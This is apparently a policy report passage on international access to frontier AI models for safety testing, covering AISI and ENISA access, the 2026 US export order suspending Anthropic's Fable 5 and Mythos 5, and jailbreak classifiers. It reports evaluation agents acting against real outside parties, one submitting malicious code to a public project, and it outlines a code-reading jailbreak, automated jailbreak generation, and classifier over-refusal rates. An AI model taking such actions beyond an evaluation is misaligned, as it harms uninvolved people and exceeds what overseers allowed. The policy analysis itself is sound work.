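The evidence is better for preparation. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre uses such findings in its advice to companies. After the Zero Energy tests, it urged companies to deal with weaknesses in internet-connected systems within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre admitted that none of its advice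 was new but said it had become more urgent.

Most of the evidence that government testing leads to repairs comes from the testers and the companies they test. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits British and American government testers with improving its protections against biological misuse. Its most detailed example is a pair of security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found them, so the example does not show that OpenAI needed foreign testers. Neither document compares how well the safeguards resisted attack before and after these repairs.

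AISI's tests also carried a risk. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, IT Brief UK reports. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, but the maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The same thing can happen at every additional institute that tests a dangerous model. But AISI also learned from the episode. Its later simulation looked for the same kind of behaviour in OpenAI's models, so an outside tester applied a lesson from one company's model to a competitor's.

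American testers might have been able to do all this without the British. CAISI has similar aims, and the American company SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy, so the necessary skills exist in the United States. But AISI may still find faults that CAISI misses. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment in late 2024. They could use such joint tests to count the serious faults that only one of them found. That count would be much better evidence on the fourth premise than a list of each institute's achievements.

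### When Washington asked for a delay

British access depended on the US government as well as on developers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems first.

By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

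On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. AISI was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American policy. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

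The interruption was short, and the December results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that AISI soon resumed work on OpenAI's models. But the interruption shows that even a close ally's experts can lose access for reasons unrelated to their competence. Reviewing a model in the United States first would do little harm if AISI received it soon afterwards and before the public did. If AISI received it only after release, people would already be using a model with any faults that only AISI could find.

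### The European Union's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the first organisations included. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic offered to include ENISA at the end of May, after lobbying from the EU, which would make it the first EU agency with access.

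ENISA then waited more than three months. Part of the delay arose in Europe because the two sides had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported in June. The US directive of 12 June complicated the talks. After Washington lifted it on 30 June, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, though it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1 (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026).

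OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had also received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). So an American developer could give a European agency rapid access when it wanted to and its government did not object.

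Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agreement allows ENISA to use Mythos only for defense. Presumably ENISA can search European systems for weaknesses, but it is less clear whether it can try to make the model misbehave. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of the model ENISA had, and a version with stronger safeguards could give different results.

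This matters for the safety argument because using a model for defence is different from testing it. If ENISA uses Mythos to find a hole in a hospital's software, the hospital benefits, but Anthropic may learn nothing about the model. The wait therefore probably harmed European defenders more than it harmed Anthropic. The harm to defenders is hard to estimate because about 200 organisations, including NATO, eventually joined Project Glasswing, and their repairs to widely used software protected Europeans too. Software that only European institutions use would have had to wait for repairs.

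#### Access as a legal right

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, and to evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Before these powers took effect, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would use them to obtain Mythos if necessary (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). It is unclear whether the powers influenced Anthropic, because the company had made its offer two months earlier.

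The think tank CEPS (2026) objected that the EU should not have to ask a private American company for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. But a legal right to examine models may not fully solve this problem. The AI Act's duties apply to developers that place a model on the European market, and a developer that withholds a model from Europe could argue that they do not apply. Regulators may therefore be able to demand less from developers as the market becomes more divided.

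The Commission also needs people who can run the tests. Its AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. It has since engaged the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone, along with France's national testing laboratory, to develop methods and carry out assessments on demand, as ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports. ENISA and the Commission's research centre planned to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026.

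### Foreign staff and the results of sensitive tests

Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. This rule can affect a laboratory's own testers. For example, the directive of 12 June forced Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees as well as its customers.

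The rule can also apply when the model is not controlled. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that some of a model's outputs may count as controlled technology. Suppose a laboratory tests whether an unreleased model can help with a chemical weapon, and the model gives an accurate answer. The tester has now received information that the law is meant to control. If the tester is a foreign national, the laboratory may have made an illegal export by running a safety test. The same problem could arise with a foreign government's evaluators, although legal exceptions allow some technology to go to partner countries.

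Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The rule covers a smaller group. Naturalised citizens are not foreign, and the term "foreign person" generally excludes permanent residents, according to Stony Brook University's *Foreign Persons Participating in Research*. The affected group is still unlikely to be small, and it may include people with scarce skills.

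Just Security proposes that laboratories vet people according to the damage they could do. Defence contractors and chip makers already do this under technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. In an AI laboratory, the levels might be as follows:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- Those who use unreleased models or run weapons or cyber evaluations would undergo a review of their contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties.
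- The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the strictest scrutiny, with continued checks after they were hired.

The laboratory would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. In most industries, recording who opened a file is enough, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

Privacy law complicates the plan. California, where most leading laboratories have their headquarters, requires an employer that commissions certain background investigations to tell the candidate and offer a copy of the report. Investigators looking for foreign spies would prefer not to disclose either the investigation or its findings. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June directive mentioned government help with vetting. Just Security suggests that officials could keep the sensitive material and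 give the laboratory only a recommendation.

Vetting would not help everyone, because no general exception covers Chinese citizens. A laboratory may need a separate licence for each one who does controlled work, and must keep that person away from the work while the application is pending. The government's policy is to refuse licences for military technology. According to Just Security, laboratories may have to exclude some Chinese employees from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, though not from using models in general.

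Losing foreign testers seems tolerable here, because other specialists can run the same chemistry tests and a laboratory can keep its Chinese employees on nearly everything else. A blanket ban on foreign staff would be far more damaging, because it would remove people who know the laboratory's systems, and replacements would take time to learn them. Chinese laboratories could face a milder version of this problem if Beijing adopts its draft controls on exporting detection tools.

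### What happened in software security

Software security is the closest precedent for AI testing that is divided by national borders. For decades, researchers have reported flaws to companies in other countries. Those companies often credit them by name in public security notices, so outsiders can count the reports.

In July 2021 China issued rules on flaws in software and network equipment, and the rules took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers in China may report a flaw to the foreign company that makes the product, but they may not give unpublished details to any other foreign organisation or person.

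That autumn, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that records what a program does and is built into a huge number of programs. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool, which was normal and responsible practice. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

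The Chinese state could use a reported flaw before the manufacturer repairs it. In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry reach other government bodies, including some connected with the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations. Microsoft had argued in November 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and that the new rules probably contributed.

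Another worry was that Chinese researchers would stop reporting to foreign companies, which would have been a serious loss because they were a major source of reports. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), by Stewart Scott and colleagues, examined whether this happened by counting the credits in large vendors' security notices before and after the rules. These counts cannot isolate the effect of the rules, because the study covered only about a year after they took effect, some researchers report anonymously, and a notice may appear months after the report. The United States had also put Qihoo 360, whose researchers had reported many flaws to Microsoft, on a trade blacklist in May 2020. A fall in Chinese credits could have come from American restrictions as well as Chinese ones.

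Vendors also share information with researchers. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that they can protect their customers. In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in its SharePoint software the day before Microsoft issued its first fix. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state, and investigated whether a member of the programme had leaked the details. It has not publicly established that anyone did.

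In August 2025 Microsoft said it had stopped giving code that demonstrates a flaw to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members now receive a written description when the repair comes out, so Chinese security companies have less time to protect their customers, many of whom use Microsoft's products. The 2021 rules gave Microsoft a reason not to trust the recipients but did not forbid it to share anything. The change is good evidence for the fifth premise, that lessons from one bloc may fail to reach the other, although here Microsoft held back the lesson to prevent misuse.

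#### Where the comparison fails

A researcher in Shanghai can buy a copy of Windows and search it for flaws at home. China's rules affect what happens after she finds one. If the provider of a hosted AI model refuses her an account, she cannot search that model for flaws at all. Fragmentation could therefore damage the testing of hosted models more than it has damaged software security. Open-weight models are closer to ordinary software in this respect.

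AI is less exposed in other ways. The provider of a hosted model can block a jailbreak for every user at once. When Microsoft issues a security fix, by contrast, many customers take weeks or months to install it, and a government that had kept the flaw secret can go on using it against them. A secret collection of jailbreaks would therefore lose its value faster than a collection of software flaws, though attackers could still use each jailbreak until the provider noticed it.

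The data are also worse for AI than for other software. Software flaws have standard identification numbers and severity scores, but AI developers have only begun to agree on how to rank jailbreaks. Nobody could yet repeat the Atlantic Council's count for faults in AI models, because developers do not publish comparable credits for the people who report them.

### Joint research between the United States and China

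Co-authored papers are a rough measure of whether researchers in different countries still work together. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of AI papers with authors in both the United States and China had roughly quadrupled since 2010. No other pair of countries produced as many joint papers. But the number grew by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth in that period.

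At the end of 2025, Will Knight of *Wired* analysed papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, and found that 141 of 5,290 (2.7 per cent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. The year before, the figure was 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent). The number of joint papers therefore grew more slowly than the conference, though the change in share is too small to establish a trend.

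These figures are based on where researchers work, not where they come from. Just Security cites a finding that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS and other leading conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Some of them now work in the United States. Former classmates in Beijing and California may exchange ideas without writing a paper together, and a count of joint papers would leave out those exchanges.

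Data on AI safety research are more limited. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimated that about 40 per cent of safety papers from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and about 12 per cent had Chinese authors. Papers with both could therefore make up at most about 12 per cent of the total, and probably made up far less. Researchers in either country can still learn from the other's published papers, so a low number of joint papers would matter more for practical knowledge that people rarely write down, such as which experiments failed.

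### Research that needs no one's permission

How much a restriction harms safety research depends on what the researchers need. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare failures is available to anyone who can read the paper. Other work requires model weights but no contact with a developer. In October 2026, for example, AISI studied whether removing dangerous material from training data made open-weight protein models safer. It found that the method worked, but that the effect might not last if someone trained the model further. A laboratory in Beijing could repeat that study without anyone's permission.

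Researchers who rely on downloaded models work with somewhat older capabilities. AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A delay of half a year may hardly matter for studying how a model refuses or why it deceives, but it matters a great deal to researchers who want to warn companies about imminent attacks.

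Open weights also cannot replace access to a developer's own safeguards. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for producing jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems. To check whether such an attack works, a researcher has to try it on the system itself, including its classifiers. AISI has also tested the monitors that developers use to supervise AI agents inside their own companies. Even paying customers cannot access these monitors. Restrictions on foreign testers harm this kind of work most, because only the developer can provide the access it needs.

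The resulting division is uneven. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. They did not need Moonshot's permission because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. A Chinese institute that wanted to test GPT-6 Astra in the same way would need OpenAI's consent, and probably Washington's. If Beijing began refusing licences for new open-weight releases, British and American testers would have the same difficulty with the next Kimi model.

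## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US export order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 excluded people by nationality. The case therefore provides some evidence on whether excluding people makes a model more or less safe.

### From release to return

Anthropic released both models, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military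 intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

Anthropic made its first correction within two days. One of Fable 5's safeguards had been acting on requests without telling users. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reposted on 11 June, Anthropic apologised and promised to send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and to let users see when this happened.

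Meanwhile, Amazon had told the White House that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring a licence before either model could go "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the order took effect at once. It did not bar American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down that night. Its other models stayed available.

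Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not extend to Fable 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were exempted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, more than 18 days after the shutdown.

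### Why treating access as an export was new

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to impose a new licence requirement on a single company confidentially. He cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

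Both grounds depend on something being exported, but people who use Fable 5 from abroad receive only its answers, not its weights. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS did not already have that power. China's Ministry of Commerce made the same distinction four months later by leaving hosted services out of its draft controls.

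The order's effect on foreigners in the United States depended on the deemed export rule, which covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot's answer releases either. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

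The government could reply that access allows distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. The essay finds the reply weak because distillation resembles the slow reverse engineering that the regulations already tolerate for object code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested relying instead on the theory that individual answers may themselves be controlled technology, the same theory that could make a laboratory's weapons test an illegal export. But Lutnick had restricted the models themselves and had not identified any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

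The order was also much broader than the danger it cited. The regulation deals with military intelligence in certain countries, but the order applied to every foreigner, including civilians in countries such as Canada. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for such a broad licence requirement.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. The government lifted the controls a week later, probably before a court had ruled on that argument.

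### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials also told Anthropic they knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report had convinced officials that jailbreaks would soon unlock the model's more dangerous abilities.

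This concern applies even if the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were minor. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so a jailbreak that completely defeated them would have given these abilities to anyone with an account.

Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had found such a jailbreak. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. A demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks of this kind in every company's models, and argued that recalling products over them would, as a general rule, stop all new releases. The company does want officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process.

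Anthropic was an interested party, partly because it had confidentially filed to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. The government may also have had other motives, since the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. These facts do not establish how dangerous the jailbreak was.

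#### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic claimed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, based on its own tests of models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic named eight of them, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

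Support from outside the company is more general. CyberScoop wrote that the capabilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge, since existing models could already scan code and explain how to exploit its flaws, but it relied on Anthropic for the comparison of particular models. The executives who signed the open letter sided with Anthropic, but their signatures are not evidence of whether Kimi K2.7 finds the same flaws.

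The US government's testers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. This second-hand account concerns how hard the safeguards are to break and does not confirm that weaker models matched Fable 5. Anyone with Amazon's report could check that claim fairly easily, because the models Anthropic named were on the market.

### What changed in the safeguards

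#### The new classifier

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier has to handle many requests that fall between clearly dangerous ones, such as a request for a chain of working exploits, and ordinary programming. For example, a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the weak points in a program. Anthropic blocks these ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may therefore reach only tasks in the margin. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says Amazon's technique unlocked a borderline task of this kind.

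Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9 per cent, and the difference would matter to an attacker who kept trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

With a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt, it would be about 10 per cent. Repeated attempts are not really independent, and the 30-day retention of conversations is meant to expose people who keep trying. Anthropic adds that whatever gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need.

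When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. If that finding is right, a blocked user might get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The new classifier may still have made Fable 5 harder to jailbreak in more dangerous ways, but Anthropic has published no figure for this.

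The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. A small increase in the error rate can affect many people because attacks are rare. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is an attack, and a stricter classifier blocks one more harmless request in every 1,000. Even if it caught every attack, it would block about ten more harmless requests for each one. Some of those requests would come from people repairing software, so blocking them would also harm safety. Security professionals had complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work even before the new classifier was introduced.

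#### Later corrections

Anthropic loosened its classifiers over the summer, starting with the one for biology, which is separate from the cybersecurity classifier and had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Staff rewrote the rules for what it should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August.

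The change to the cybersecurity classifier came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the change as a response to customers' feedback. Users of the programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now allowed people to use the model to find vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits still went to an Opus model. Two months after Fable 5's return, Anthropic permitted most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

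The 60 per cent figure combines the effects of a more accurate classifier and a more permissive rule, so readers cannot tell from it how much accuracy improved. Anthropic also had two outside organisations test the new safeguards, in addition to automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe class.

#### Reporting and testing

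Amazon's finding had reached Anthropic indirectly. On 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme that lets researchers submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks directly. The announcement does not mention jailbreaks in other fields, such as biology.

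Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for their research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. CAISI may therefore find faults sooner. Anthropic made no such promises to foreign governments in the announcement, although it called the arrangement a possible template for global coordination.

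### What the suspension reveals about the safety argument

Everyone lost access to Fable 5, so researchers cannot separate the effect of excluding foreigners from the effect of withdrawing the model. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept their access, and Anthropic could have compared the faults Americans reported with those all users had reported earlier. The 26 June exemption divided access by country, but only for Mythos 5 and a few selected organisations.

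The suspension removed users and testers, as the first premise requires. Ordinary use ended three days after release, before Anthropic could have learned much from it. The order also kept foreign employees away from both models for two weeks, while the company was training the new classifier. Some of them may have been the best people to work on it. Anthropic still finished the classifier, though their absence may have slowed the work.

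While the models were shut down, their undiscovered faults could not harm anyone, so the main effect on learning was a delay of a little under three weeks. The delay could have mattered if Anthropic had been about to release a successor with the same faults, but it had two months of renewed use to learn from before Fable 5.1. Its customers used other models during the shutdown, and any harm from those should be included in an assessment of the suspension.

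The case gives some support to the premise that developers use what people reveal to make systems safer. Anthropic added a new classifier in response to a report from testers, then corrected it in response to customer complaints. The order probably sped up the addition of the classifier, because Anthropic considered the reported technique minor and might otherwise have addressed it later or not at all. But Anthropic's change to its hidden safeguard on 11 June shows that it could act within days without an order.

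Amazon, an American company and one of Anthropic's partners, found the flaw, so the discovery did not depend on customers abroad. This is only weak evidence against the argument's premise that foreign users reveal things others miss, because it is one finding from the first three days. The technique also involved computer code, which is much the same everywhere. A fault in how Fable 5 handles Hausa or Indian police procedure would have tested the premise better.

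Amazon's success is also weak evidence that hired testers cannot replace outside users, because thousands of hours of testing before release had not blocked a technique that Amazon demonstrated within days. However, Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so its testers may have known of similar ones and considered them tolerable.

The hardest premise to judge from this case is that restriction prevents less harm than it causes. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, barring foreigners from Fable 5 because of it prevented very little harm. If officials were right that a more powerful jailbreak was coming, the suspension may have allowed time to prepare for it. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it knew of no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, but the public had had only three days to look for one. The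 case doesn't test the premise that lessons fail to spread between blocs, because it didn't depend on whether a developer in another country learned of the flaw or the remedy.

### Reactions abroad

Foreign politicians mostly treated the shutdown as a question of dependence. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described it as the first time Washington had in effect used the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. Benjamin Haddad, the French minister delegate for Europe, wrote in a post quoted by Euronews (2026) that Europe could not remain an open market for technologies controlled elsewhere. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, thought the order was an inevitable result of technology's role in war, not a mistake. A Dutch politician called for the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

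On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making it normal for states to cut off foreign services. Two days later, President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit in Evian, where President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a lunch. Macron warned that European economies and the American AI companies themselves would be in danger if the United States could switch off its models overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, voiced similar concerns. According to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), Macron aimed to secure European access through "trusted partners".

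These responses could affect safety in opposite ways. Access through trusted partners would keep European experts working on the leading American models. National models would protect a country from a foreign shutdown, but each developer would probably have fewer users and testers to learn from. Small developers might also struggle to match the safeguards of a company like Anthropic.

### Whether other orders followed

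The government also restricted an OpenAI release that month, but by making a request. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release and complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

As of early December 2026, no similar order for another company's model appears to have become public. One could still exist, because "is informed" letters are confidential and the one to Anthropic became known only when the company announced it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised this approach as ad hoc and transactional.

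In November BIS extended its controls to remote access to chips, but not to models. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Remote Access Security Act had not become law, so the bureau's authority for parts of this rule is also unclear. The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's control on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American developers therefore have no published threshold in the export rules for judging when a model might be suspended as Fable 5 was.

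## Whether safety depends on shared standards

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about how serious a jailbreak was, they had no common scale to settle it. Published accounts also differ on who found the jailbreak. Anthropic mentioned a report from Amazon, while *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, refers to researchers at Amazon and several other companies.

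The fifth premise, which concerns parties that trust each other much less, is that lessons learned in one bloc do not reach the other. Shared safety standards might help those lessons spread, but "standard" can mean a scale for describing faults, a test, a threshold for action or a duty to report, and two countries could share any one of these without the others.

### What each kind of standard passes on

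| Standard | What one party can learn from another | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and severity scales | How urgent a reported fault is | Whether its own model has the fault |
| Tests | Whether its own model has the fault, and how it compares with others | What result is good enough |
| Thresholds for action | When others intend to add safeguards or hold back a model | Whether they will do so |
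| Duties to report incidents | That something has gone wrong, while there is time to respond | How to prevent it, unless the report explains the cause |

Without common definitions, even incident counts are unreliable. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mostly Chinese experts, gives a count of about 400 documented AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that such databases rely on news articles. Part of the rise may therefore reflect journalists' growing interest in AI.

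Common tests are further along. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the American security company Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Its test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests covers 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also means that a developer in Shanghai has to trust an American company's results without being able to check them.

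Companies have each written thresholds in their own terms. By December 2025, twelve had published policies on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities "High" or "Critical", Anthropic uses numbered safety levels, and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". Google cannot tell from OpenAI's "Critical" label whether its own model would qualify.

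The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has tried to bring these policies closer together. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member's policy covers advanced cyber threats, but that members find it hard to set the thresholds and to tell when a model has crossed one. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) left open what baseline developers should use to judge how much risk a model adds.

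Even identical thresholds would leave open how each company will respond when one is crossed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that companies' policies specify what will trigger a response but include little about how a company will decide on one. He expects that in a crisis, companies and governments will either hold the important conversations for the first time or act without knowing each other's reasoning.

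### Harm from the weakest model

The case for shared standards rests on four claims. Harms from AI cross borders, so people depend on safeguards in other countries. Safety findings from one country help researchers in another only if they can compare those findings with their own. Where rules differ, developers favor the places with the weakest rules, and attackers look for the systems with the weakest safeguards. A divided market also makes it harder to agree on common rules.

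Harms from fraud and cyberattacks clearly cross borders, and an attacker can choose which model to use. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced a comparison of four leading models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, all built from publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons or hacking.

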